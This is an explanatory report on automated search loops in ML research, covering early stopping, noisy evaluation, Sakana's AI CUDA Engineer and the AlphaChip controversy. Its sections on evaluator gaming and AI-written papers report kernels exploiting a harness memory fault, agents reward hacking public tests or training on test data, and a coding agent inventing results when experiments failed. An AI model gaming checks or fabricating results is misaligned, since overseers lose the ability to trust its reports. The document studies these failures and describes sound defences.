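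In SkyPilot's experiment, Claude Code set up a small cascade without being told to. It had 13 H100 GPUs and three faster H200s, which completed about 9% more training steps in five minutes. The same script scored about 0.005 bits per byte better on an H200. Claude Code therefore tried ideas on the H100s and repeated the best two or three on the H200s. Some rankings changed, including that of one learning-rate setting that sometimes won on H100s but consistently lost on H200s.

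The mixed hardware also makes SkyPilot's later results hard to interpret. After about the 420th experiment, the best score improved by 0.003, from 0.977 to 0.974, which is less than the difference in score between the two types of GPU. Some of that improvement may come from the faster hardware.

### Stopping weak runs early

A training run produces a loss from its first minutes, so the executor can stop it early. A simple rule is to stop any run whose loss is higher than earlier runs had at the same point.

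Successive halving turns this into a tournament. All candidates train for a short time, the better half continue for twice as long, and so on until one is left. With 16 candidates and a full training time of 16 hours, the tournament looks like this:

| Candidates still training | Trained up to | Additional GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 hour | 16 |
| 8 | 2 hours | 8 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 8 |
| 2 | 8 hours | 8 |
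| 1 | 16 hours | 8 |

The total is 48 GPU-hours, compared with 256 for training all 16 to the end. The winner still trains for 16 hours, so this method also saves compute without letting the loop run more rounds one after another in the same time.

Successive halving can drop a candidate that starts slowly but would have finished best. A related method, Hyperband, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times and giving every candidate a longer first stage in some of the runs.

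Another approach is to predict the rest of the learning curve, the graph of loss against training time. Suppose the loss follows L(t) = a + b/√t, where t is in hours, and two runs have these invented losses:

| | After 1 hour | After 4 hours | Predicted after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3.60 | 3.28 | 3.02 |
| Run B | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.13 |

Two measurements are enough to work out a and b. For run A, the drop of 0.32 equals b/2, so b = 0.64 and a = 2.96. Run B has the lower loss at both measurements, so successive halving would keep it, but the formula favours run A because its loss is falling faster. This prediction can be wrong if the loss stops following the formula. Many training recipes lower the learning rate near the end, which can cause a late drop in loss that the early part of the curve doesn't show.

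A language model can use the same kind of reasoning without a formula. In one chemistry contest, AIRA2 added an extra prediction task to a model, and the score fell. A greedy rule would have discarded the idea at that point, but the agent saw in the log that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the loss was still falling. It trained a larger model for longer. The result was good enough for a bronze medal, and later changes raised it to gold.

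### AdaEva and partial evaluation

Some tests consist of many separate problems. A route-planning program, for example, has to do well on many maps, but a few may be enough to show that it is bad. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an evaluation method that takes advantage of this. It can be added to an existing loop without changing how the loop writes or selects candidates.

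AdaEva has two versions. AdaEva-S applies successive halving to the number of test problems, starting with five per candidate and dropping about a fifth of the candidates at each step. AdaEva-R uses racing, which adds one problem at a time after the first five and runs a statistical test on the results so far. It drops candidates that are clearly worse, but keeps them all if the differences could be due to chance. The race ends when the population reaches its intended size or when two steps in a row remove no candidates.

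Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions in three existing loops, mainly with two open coding models. The tasks were packing items into bins, planning routes, scheduling jobs and numerical optimization. For comparison, they ran each loop with a fixed number of problems per candidate, which was one, a quarter, half or all of them. Every method had the same total number of evaluations.

AdaEva tried 2.5 to 10.1 times as many candidates as full evaluation. On held-out problems, one of its two versions ranked first in 11 of the 14 combinations of loop, task and model. Full evaluation, the usual default, was among the two worst of the six methods in 11 of the 12 combinations that didn't involve numerical optimization. It gave the most precise scores but left little budget for searching. In one route-planning setup, each generation of ten new candidates used 640 of the 6,400 available evaluations,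 so the search ended after ten generations.

The number of problems needed to judge a candidate varied greatly between tasks. In bin packing, the candidates ranked in the same order on every problem, so one problem was enough, and AdaEva-R dropped 93% of candidates at the first opportunity. In numerical optimization, judging candidates by a single problem led to a final score of 0.20, while every other method scored above 0.33. AdaEva-R used about 23 of the 72 optimization problems per candidate. Users rarely know in advance which kind of task they have, which is the best argument for an adaptive method.

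These savings show how much further a fixed number of evaluations goes. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how much compute AdaEva needs to reach a given score, and they left out the cost of the language model, which has to write all the additional candidates. In the route-planning setup, AdaEva-R used about 12.5 of the 64 problems per candidate, which is a fivefold saving. If writing a candidate cost as much as 20 evaluations, the saving would be

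(64 + 20) ÷ (12.5 + 20) ≈ 2.6 times.

The model's share of the cost varies between loops. In SkyPilot's experiment, Claude Code cost about $9 and the GPUs about $260. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, the agent that wrote the changes was the largest expense.

### Discovery Loop's bet on parallel experiments

Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean founded in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, plans to run thousands of experiments in parallel in the hope of speeding up research. It also plans to apply its machine-learning results to its own technology first.

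*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43. Half of that money would rent about 34,000 H100 GPUs for a year at SkyPilot's price of $2 an hour each. Much of the company's early work went into what amounts to an executor. Within days of the launch, the team began building its own version control, file system and cluster scheduler, which control when and where experiments run.

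The plan makes most sense for work that divides into many separate problems. Dean describes agents improving different parts of the company's models and infrastructure, and these searches can run in parallel. Extra machines would help much less with a single idea that needs a long training run at every step.

Dean also reports that the company has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", but doesn't define the term. If each loop is a single five-minute experiment, SkyPilot's 16 GPUs could run 5,000 of them in less than three days, but if each is a search with a hundred experiments, the total is half a million experiments. The count doesn't show how many of the loops improved anything, how large the improvements were or whether they carried over to a held-out test. The company has shared early results with a small group of other companies, but Dean's announcement doesn't include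 any.

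## How evaluation scores mislead a search

A loop keeps the candidates with the best scores, so it also selects for any errors that raise a score. Random noise averages out to zero over all candidates, but on average it inflates the winners' scores.

### Luck in the best score

Suppose a loop tries n candidates that are all exactly as good as the starting script. Each score differs from the truth by random noise with standard deviation σ, a measure of the noise's typical size. The best score will still look like an improvement. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best score exceeds the truth by these amounts on average:

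| Candidates | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | 1.0σ | 1.8σ | 2.5σ | 3.2σ |

Karpathy's autoresearch runs about 100 experiments overnight. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte (an invented figure), the best score would appear to be an improvement of about 0.005 by morning, even if no edit had helped. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

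A lucky record can also block real improvements. Say the starting script's true score is 1.000 bits per byte, and a useless edit happens to score 0.995, which becomes the record. A later edit improves the true score to 0.997. With σ = 0.002, this edit has only a 16% chance of beating the record, so the loop will probably reject it. It would have had a 93% chance of beating 1.000. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this lock-in. They found signs of it in their experiments, but couldn't tell whether it did much harm, because few of the later candidates were real improvements.

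How much of an observed gain to believe depends on how much the candidates really differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true effects, and σ the noise in a measured gain. If the true effects average zero and both quantities follow normal distributions, then

expected true gain = observed gain × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences. With σ = 0.002 and τ = 0.001, it is one fifth, so the expected real gain for an observed gain of 0.005 is 0.001. With τ = 0.004, it is four fifths, and the expected real gain is 0.004.

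A loop can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of its measured gains, but the estimate may be poor. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), which studies the same problem in online experiments at Meta, warns that such corrections depend heavily on this estimate.

Most edits to a working program make it worse, so the average effect μ is usually negative. The expected true gain is then

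μ + (observed gain − μ) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²),

which is above zero only if the observed gain exceeds −μσ²/τ². If the average edit makes the script worse by 0.002, with τ = 0.001 and σ = 0.002, the loop should reject any gain below 0.008.

Hu and Tang studied loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones improved on the current instruction. In separate runs, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop selected instructions using 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

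Sometimes the whole gain disappears when candidates are tested with more attempts per task. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined 16 runs of two loops, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, on the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The loops had given each candidate one attempt per task and recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. With eight attempts per task, the results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2 points.

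### Remedies for noise

A loop can reduce noise by running each candidate k times with different random seeds, which set the random choices in each run, and averaging the scores. If one run's score has standard deviation σ, the average has standard deviation σ/√k. Four runs halve the noise, but with the same compute the loop can then try only a quarter as many candidates. Many researchers don't repeat their experiments enough. *SERA* (2026), which analyses 234 evaluation runs of coding agents, reports that many published gains are smaller than one standard deviation of the noise between runs.

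Re-testing only the winners takes less compute than testing every candidate repeatedly. With 100 candidates, one run each plus four new runs for the best five makes 120 runs, compared with 400 for testing every candidate four times. The new scores have to replace the original one, because including it in the average would bring back some of the luck that helped the candidate get selected. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop that first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It later re-runs the top candidates with new seeds and credits a gain only if it clearly exceeds the noise.

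Another remedy is to require a minimum margin. The loop in *AutoScientists* accepts gains above 2σ, repeats smaller ones with a second seed and rejects everything else. This works well for a single candidate, but false gains are likely in a long search. If 100 candidates are exactly as good as the current one, and the loop knows the current one's score accurately, the chance that at least one exceeds the margin is

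1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

A margin of about 3.3σ would reduce this to 5%, but it would also reject many real improvements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares acceptance rules over 30 runs. A Bonferroni-style rule, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, improved the system by 2.35 points on average. Taking the best candidate from each batch improved it by 7.04 points, even though some promotions were false, including 3 of 14 in one run. REUSE, the paper's proposed method, improved it by 7.02 points and made only 4 promotions in that run, none false.

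Hu and Tang's stricter rules also failed to beat greedy acceptance over whole runs, so strict rules may do little for the search itself. The case for a held-out test is stronger, because it measures how much the loop actually achieved. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection. This removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a held-out test also needs to be large.

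### Reusing the same test

Repeated runs don't help if the test itself is unrepresentative. If a test of 16 questions happens to include many about dates, an instruction that helps only with dates will score well every time. The more often a loop uses the same questions to select candidates, the more chances it has to pick one that benefits from such quirks. A held-out test is no longer an independent check once the loop uses it for selection.

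In theory, the error can grow large. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, analyse a scheme called the ladder, which reveals only whether each submitted model beats the best so far. This limits how much a search can learn about the test. With T submissions, there are at most

N = (T − 1)! ÷ [(j − 1)! (T − j)!]

possible histories up to the j-th improvement, counting the first model as an improvement. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured error rate of the model at that point differs from its true error rate by at most

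√(ln(2N/δ) ÷ 2n),

where n is the number of test examples. To cover all improvements at once with 95% confidence, the allowed 5% chance of failure can be split equally among them. On a test of 5,000 examples, the limit is then 4.7 percentage points after 50 submissions and 7 improvements. For 1,000 submissions and 20 improvements, it would be about 10 points, or 3 points with 50,000 examples.

These limits cover the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller. Bertran and colleagues think this is because good training recipes are simple to describe. They had an agent develop a small language model with about 30 non-default settings, and a second agent compress the recipe into a short message. Other agents then followed the message without seeing the validation data or the original code. A 16-token message was enough to match the original's held-out score, but an 8-token message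 wasn't. A message that short can't contain much information about individual test examples.

Across eight datasets, agents that learned only whether they had improved did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. Hiding exact scores therefore seems to be a precaution against overfitting that doesn't hurt performance. Agents overfit seriously when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score no matter what. The validation score was then more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

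Hu and Tang found much larger errors than Bertran and colleagues did in their ordinary runs, but Hu and Tang's tests were also much smaller. They used 16 to 256 questions, while Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples for most datasets. Running a loop for thousands of rounds is less of a problem if the test is large and the agent can't read it.

Even so, better selection could help on practical tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an experiment on Kaggle contests in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real agent could choose this way, so the figure is an upper limit on the benefit. Reusing the validation data is only one cause of the gap. Noise, bugs and agents that inflate their own reported scores also contribute.

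### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Unlike noise, evaluator gaming produces the same false score on a second run. A well-known example is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that rewrites operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as faster kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Each kernel had to match the PyTorch version's output within a small tolerance. The language models' prompt included up to five earlier kernels that had passed this check, sorted from slowest to fastest.

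KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 kernel-writing tasks. The system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. The reported speedups reached 50 times or more for a few operations, and the announcement, quoted in Import AI (2025), advertised "speedups as high as 10—100x".

Outside users who examined the kernels couldn't confirm the speedups. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that within four days, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit had let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

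*Kevin* (2025), a paper about another system that writes kernels, describes what seems to be the same fault in KernelBench's test harness, the code that runs and checks the kernels. The harness ran the PyTorch version first and the new kernel immediately afterwards, so the new kernel could write its output to memory that still held PyTorch's correct answers. A kernel that calculated only part of the result would then pass the check. Running the new kernel first fixes the problem.

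If an evaluation doesn't detect when a kernel skips work, a search for speed will favour kernels that do so, because they are fast. Even if only 1 in 200 proposals skipped work undetected, a search with 1,000 proposals would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. That kernel could then appear in later prompts as an example of a fast and correct solution.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They tested a revised system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Individual false speedups had been as high as 120 times.

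Some of the flaws were in the tasks rather than the harness. For example, if all the correct outputs are close to zero, a kernel that returns only zeros may fall within the tolerance. The follow-up introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with varied inputs and measures its running time in several ways. The best kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, so the method produces real improvements, though much smaller ones than Sakana had announced.

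### Gaming in longer searches

The problem persists with newer models. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from 2026, covers thousands of searches with three frontier models. The agents improved programs using public tests, and the researchers then scored the results on hidden tests. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimizations raised the public score but not the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

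The paper calls all these cases reward hacking, but that definition seems too broad because it includes programs that overfit the public tests without exploiting any fault in them. The figures are still a useful measure of how often a rising score is misleading. Asking the agents to criticize their own work lowered the share of these cases by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench settings, but had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made things worse.

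### Defences against gaming

The most basic defence is to prevent a candidate from editing the scoring code, reading the answers or reporting its own score. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation data outside the agent's workspace and returned only the result of each test. Withholding the answers also prevents an agent from training a model on the test questions, as some agents did in PostTrainBench, a benchmark of automated model training.

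Locking the files wouldn't have stopped the memory exploit, however, because the kernels used it without changing the harness. A candidate also has to run in memory that has never held the correct answers.

Independent correctness checks can catch errors that the main evaluator misses. One check is to test the winning candidates on new inputs with different sizes and distributions. Another is to compare a result with physical limits, as Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. An H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the usual 16-bit precision, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears faster than that, something is wrong. Tasks like Google's job scheduling, where every candidate is correct by construction, need fewer of these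 checks.

Language models can also check code before it runs. Lange and colleagues tuned three of them to detect compilation, memory and numerical errors, with accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73%. These checks helped their loop avoid wasting GPU time on broken kernels, but they are too unreliable to prove that a kernel is correct.

Finally, people can audit the winners, which takes little time because there are only a few. The Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends this because new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the known ones. In one common pattern, a program contains a new kernel but calls a standard library function instead. The output is correct, so an automatic check may pass it, but a person who reads the code can see the problem.

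### Scores given by a language model

The AI Scientist uses a language model, o4-mini, to review the papers it produces. The model writes five reviews of each paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* compares the model's decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's figures for human reviewers come from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers independently.

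| | Human reviewers | AI reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | AI reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The 2025 papers are the fairest test because they appeared after the model's training data ended.

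The paper concludes that the AI reviewer performs about as well as people. Their balanced accuracy is similar, but they make opposite errors. The AI reviewer accepts far more weak papers, which is a serious fault in a loop where most candidates are weak. Suppose 10 of 100 generated papers deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the AI reviewer would accept about 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the accepted papers would deserve it. At the human error rates, the figure would be 24%.

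The developers also submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 ICLR workshop, where human reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, probably high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They had also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, so one success in three overstates how well the unfiltered system would have done.

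A reviewer who sees only the finished paper may not notice that the results are invented. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran experiments for ten research tasks, and in eight of them the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. When an experiment failed to run, the agent tended to generate plausible numbers instead, even when told not to. A test of ten tasks with an early-2025 model is weak evidence of how often current agents do this, but it shows why a loop's evaluator should calculate the scores itself and not rely on the agent's report.

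Chen and colleagues also tested language models as judges. The models' scores differed from a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other. The models caught more invented results than the human reviewers, mainly because they could inspect the code and execution logs, while the humans mostly read the papers.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the experiments significantly higher scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The same Claude model had produced the experiments, so it may be biased towards its own output, or it may give higher scores in general.

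### Which problems suit an automated search

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied automated loops, mainly OpenEvolve, to 11 problems in computer systems, such as scheduling and data transfer. They conclude that a suitable problem has three properties. The first two, which any loop needs, are reliable evaluations that give trustworthy scores and efficient evaluations that keep runs quick and inexpensive. The third is isolated changes, meaning the loop only has to edit a small part of the system.

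One of their best results meets all three. The task was to divide work among GPUs for a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parts for each input. The evolved program took 3.7 milliseconds to rearrange the parts, compared with 19.6 for an unpublished program from a leading AI company, and balanced the work equally well. The search took about five hours and cost less than $10.

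The cases described above fit the criteria to different degrees:

| Task | Isolated changes | Reliable evaluation | Efficient evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's job-scheduling formula | yes | yes, confirmed on held-out workloads | yes, in a simulator |
| GPU kernels in the AI CUDA Engineer | yes | no, because of faults in the harness and tasks | yes |
| Instructions scored on 16 questions | yes | no, too noisy | yes |
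| Papers by The AI Scientist | no | no, the AI reviewer accepts many weak papers | no, several hours per paper |

Reliability is the hardest of these properties to judge in advance. An evaluator has to withstand a search that runs thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which is much harder than judging a few programs written by people. Cheng and colleagues argue that performance problems in computer systems naturally have reliable evaluators, because anyone can run a program and measure it. But the AI CUDA Engineer got past the check on its GPU kernels, even though the PyTorch version supplied the right answer.

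Cheng and colleagues had similar trouble. In a task about detecting failures in groups of AI agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and still scored highly. When the team tested cloud-scheduling programs on only one pattern of machine availability, the search produced programs that did worse on other patterns. The team recommends varied workloads, several measures of quality and tests designed to expose cheating.

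The paper's explanation that slow evaluations lead to poor results is less convincing. Its example is compressing a neural network's weights, which it says can take more than 12 hours per "evolution cycle". The evolved program failed, with 14.2% worse perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at a similar level of compression. But the paper's summary of results lists 12 hours for the whole search of 200 rounds, or less than four minutes per round, so slow evaluation doesn't obviously explain the failure.

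Most of the searches by Cheng and colleagues relied on simulators, which can give scores that are precise and repeatable but don't match the real system. They suggest refining a simulator until its measurements agree with those from real machines. AlphaChip's proxy cost, a quick estimate of a chip layout's quality, may also differ from the layout's actual quality.

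## AlphaChip and the search for chip layouts

AlphaChip is a Google system that arranges the parts of a computer chip. It doesn't change the circuit itself, unlike AlphaEvolve, which removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its chips. But outside researchers have found that on public designs, simulated annealing, a much simpler method from the 1980s, usually scores better with far less computing.

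### The placement problem

Engineers divide a modern chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block may hold a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. The netlist records which parts must be wired together. The task is to position every part so that the block is fast, small and power-efficient.

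Long wires slow signals down and use more power. Each signal has to arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock. Its slack is the time it has to spare, which is negative if the signal arrives late. Engineers look at the worst negative slack, which is the slack of the signal that misses its deadline by the most, and the total negative slack, which is the sum for all late signals. Placing connected parts close together shortens the wires, but it can cause congestion, where too many wires run through one area and may not all fit.

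### How AlphaChip builds a layout

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) first described the method. A program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, which had about 30 rows and 30 columns in the paper's experiments. AlphaChip then places the macros one at a time, from largest to smallest. For each macro, a neural network called the policy assigns a probability to every grid cell. A mask rules out the grid cells where the macro would overlap another or make an area too dense, and AlphaChip chooses among the rest.

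Once all the macros are in place, a force model positions the clusters. It treats connections as springs, which pull harder as the connected parts get further apart. It also pushes overlapping parts away from each other. The clusters move under these forces in small steps.

The finished layout then receives a reward, which is minus its proxy cost:

reward = −(wirelength + γ · density + λ · congestion)

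Google released the code for this calculation only in compiled form, so a group at the University of California, San Diego, had to reconstruct it. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes the three terms. The program estimates the wire needed for each connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around all the points the connection joins. If the points are at (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9), the estimate is 5 + 6 = 11. The wirelength term is the average of these estimates, relative to the size of the block. The density term measures how full the most crowded 10% of grid cells are, and the congestion term averages the highest 5% of values for wiring demand.

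The weights γ and λ strongly affect how much wirelength counts toward the cost, and Google has given different values for them. The 2021 paper in *Nature* gives 0.01 for both, the public code uses 1 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and Google engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both. In 18 AlphaChip runs on Ariane, an open-source processor, wirelength averaged 0.106, density 0.528 and congestion 1.047. With both weights at 0.5, the cost is 0.893, and wirelength accounts for 12% of it. With both at 0.01, wirelength would account for 87%.

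### How the policy learns

The reward is zero until the last macro is placed. A layout with 133 macros therefore gives one score for 133 choices, and the policy needs many layouts to learn which choices mattered.

AlphaChip updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. A second network predicts the reward from a partly finished layout. PPO makes the choices behind a layout more likely if the actual reward is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower. PPO also limits the size of each change. With a limit of 20%, for example, if a grid cell had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% in one update does not further improve the training objective.

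Pre-training is meant to prepare the policy for new blocks. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained a network to predict the quality of 10,000 layouts of five different blocks, and used most of that network as the first part of the policy. They then trained the policy on up to 20 blocks from Google's TPUs. The resulting policy could lay out a new block in less than a second, or train on it for a few more hours to improve the layout. Results on a test block improved as the number of training blocks rose from 2 to 5 to 20. On Ariane, the pre-trained policy settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one that started from scratch.

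Unlike AlphaEvolve, whose proposer has fixed weights, AlphaChip stores its experience in its weights, so it can carry that experience from one chip to the next. It starts each layout from an empty grid rather than building on an archived one. Its drawback is that it needs hundreds of thousands of layouts, compared with thousands of samples for AlphaEvolve.

### Why AlphaChip needs a proxy

A full evaluation uses commercial design software, which positions the standard cells, routes the wires and measures timing, power and area. This takes many hours per layout, and sometimes more than a day. At ten hours each, 100,000 layouts would take one machine about 114 years. Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a reward that took a few milliseconds to compute. At five milliseconds each, scoring 100,000 layouts would take about eight minutes.

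A fast score is useful only if it ranks better layouts higher. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and found little relation between the proxy cost and the final measurements. Their later paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, accepted by a journal in December 2025, repeated the test with 30 layouts and a newer chip technology. They used Kendall's τ, which compares how two measures rank the same layouts. The share of pairs ranked in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 1 means the measures agree on every pair, and 0 means they agree on half, as they would by chance.

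| Final measurement | τ with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the routed wires | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.09 | 55% |
| Area of standard cells | 0.06 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.05 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, two unrelated measures would often give a τ of 0.1 or more by chance, so the correlations in the last three rows could be due to chance. The proxy cost is somewhat correlated with wire length and power, but hardly at all with timing.

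Google researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) dispute the original test in *That Chip Has Sailed* because it covered one design in an old technology and only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the results in the San Diego paper. They add that machine learning often relies on weak proxies, such as next-word prediction for language models. Their objection to the cut-off is fair, because correlations usually look weaker among layouts of similar quality. The proxy may still be good at rejecting bad layouts, but a search that is going well has to choose among good ones, and the proxy gives little help in predicting which of those will have better timing.

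### Google's claims and its use of AlphaChip

In the 2020 paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks that it hadn't trained on. Commercial software completed and measured every layout. AlphaChip took up to six hours per block, while the human designers had worked for several weeks with feedback from the software. AlphaChip's layouts had better worst negative slack than the designers' on all five blocks, but worse total negative slack on three. They used less power on three blocks. AlphaChip did better overall than RePlAce, an academic placement program that was faster but produced unusable layouts for three blocks.

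Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) made the result famous with *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. They reported that the method took less than six hours to do work that took engineers months, and that its layouts were "superior or comparable" to the engineers' in all key metrics. On the day the paper appeared, Goldie and Mirhoseini added in an update to *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that Google had used the methods in production for its next TPUs.

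Goldie and colleagues later reported that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p, 25 in the following generation, Trillium, and 7 in its Axion processors. They also described a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the finished layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Google hasn't named the tools because their licences forbid public comparisons.

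### The comparison with simulated annealing

Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and changes it at random, for example by swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, it keeps the change with probability

exp(−Δ/T),

where the temperature T falls during the run. With T = 0.005, the method accepts an increase of 0.005 in the proxy cost 37% of the time. By the time T has fallen to 0.001, it does so less than 1% of the time. Accepting some bad changes early on helps it leave a layout that no single change can improve. Simulated annealing is itself an automated loop, with random edits in place of a trained proposer, and it learns nothing that it could use on the next chip.

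In the 2020 paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues ran simulated annealing 128 times on each of five chip blocks, using different settings. Its best layouts had about 14% longer wires and 24% more congestion than AlphaChip's, based on proxy estimates.

In 2022, a group inside Google argued in a manuscript called "Stronger Baselines" that simulated annealing wins if set up properly. Google didn't approve the manuscript for publication. Goldie and colleagues say that a review committee found its conclusions unsupported by its experiments, and that simple scripts gave much better AlphaChip results than it reported. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that in 2022 Google fired an engineer who had tried to publish the manuscript.

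The 2023 replication by Cheng and colleagues gave outsiders their first detailed comparison. It tested three open processor designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324), in both 45-nanometre and the newer 12-nanometre manufacturing technology. Simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five, while AlphaChip had a better total negative slack in four. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements for the two larger designs. Simulated annealing also had the lower proxy cost on each of 17 older test circuits.

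Two other critics took their AlphaChip figures from the San Diego group's experiments, so their comparisons aren't independent replications. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told *Communications of the ACM* that Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce on average, compared with 17% more for simulated annealing. Igor Markov, who has published a critical review of the *Nature* paper, compared running times.

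*Nature* investigated the criticisms and published an addendum, rather than a correction, in September 2024. That month, Google named the system AlphaChip and announced a checkpoint containing the weights of a policy pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

### Google's reply and the updated assessment

In their November 2024 reply, Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego group tested a different and weaker method. They say AlphaChip loses its main advantage without pre-training, and they compare leaving it out to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, before it had seen a game. On Ariane, a policy without pre-training had needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six. They also object that the replication used too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested chip technologies that Google no longer works with.

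Cheng and colleagues designed their updated assessment to meet these objections:

| | Google's *Nature* paper | 2023 replication | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | none | Google's checkpoint |
| Parallel jobs generating layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They also doubled the training from the suggested 200 iterations to 400. They kept eight GPUs because a later paper by Google researchers had recommended that setup, and because fewer parallel jobs should make training slower but not worse.

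They appear to have run AlphaChip correctly, because their layout for Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane had a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's published run. But simulated annealing reached 0.750 in 11 hours on a single 80-thread job, while AlphaChip took 55 hours with eight GPUs and hundreds of processor threads.

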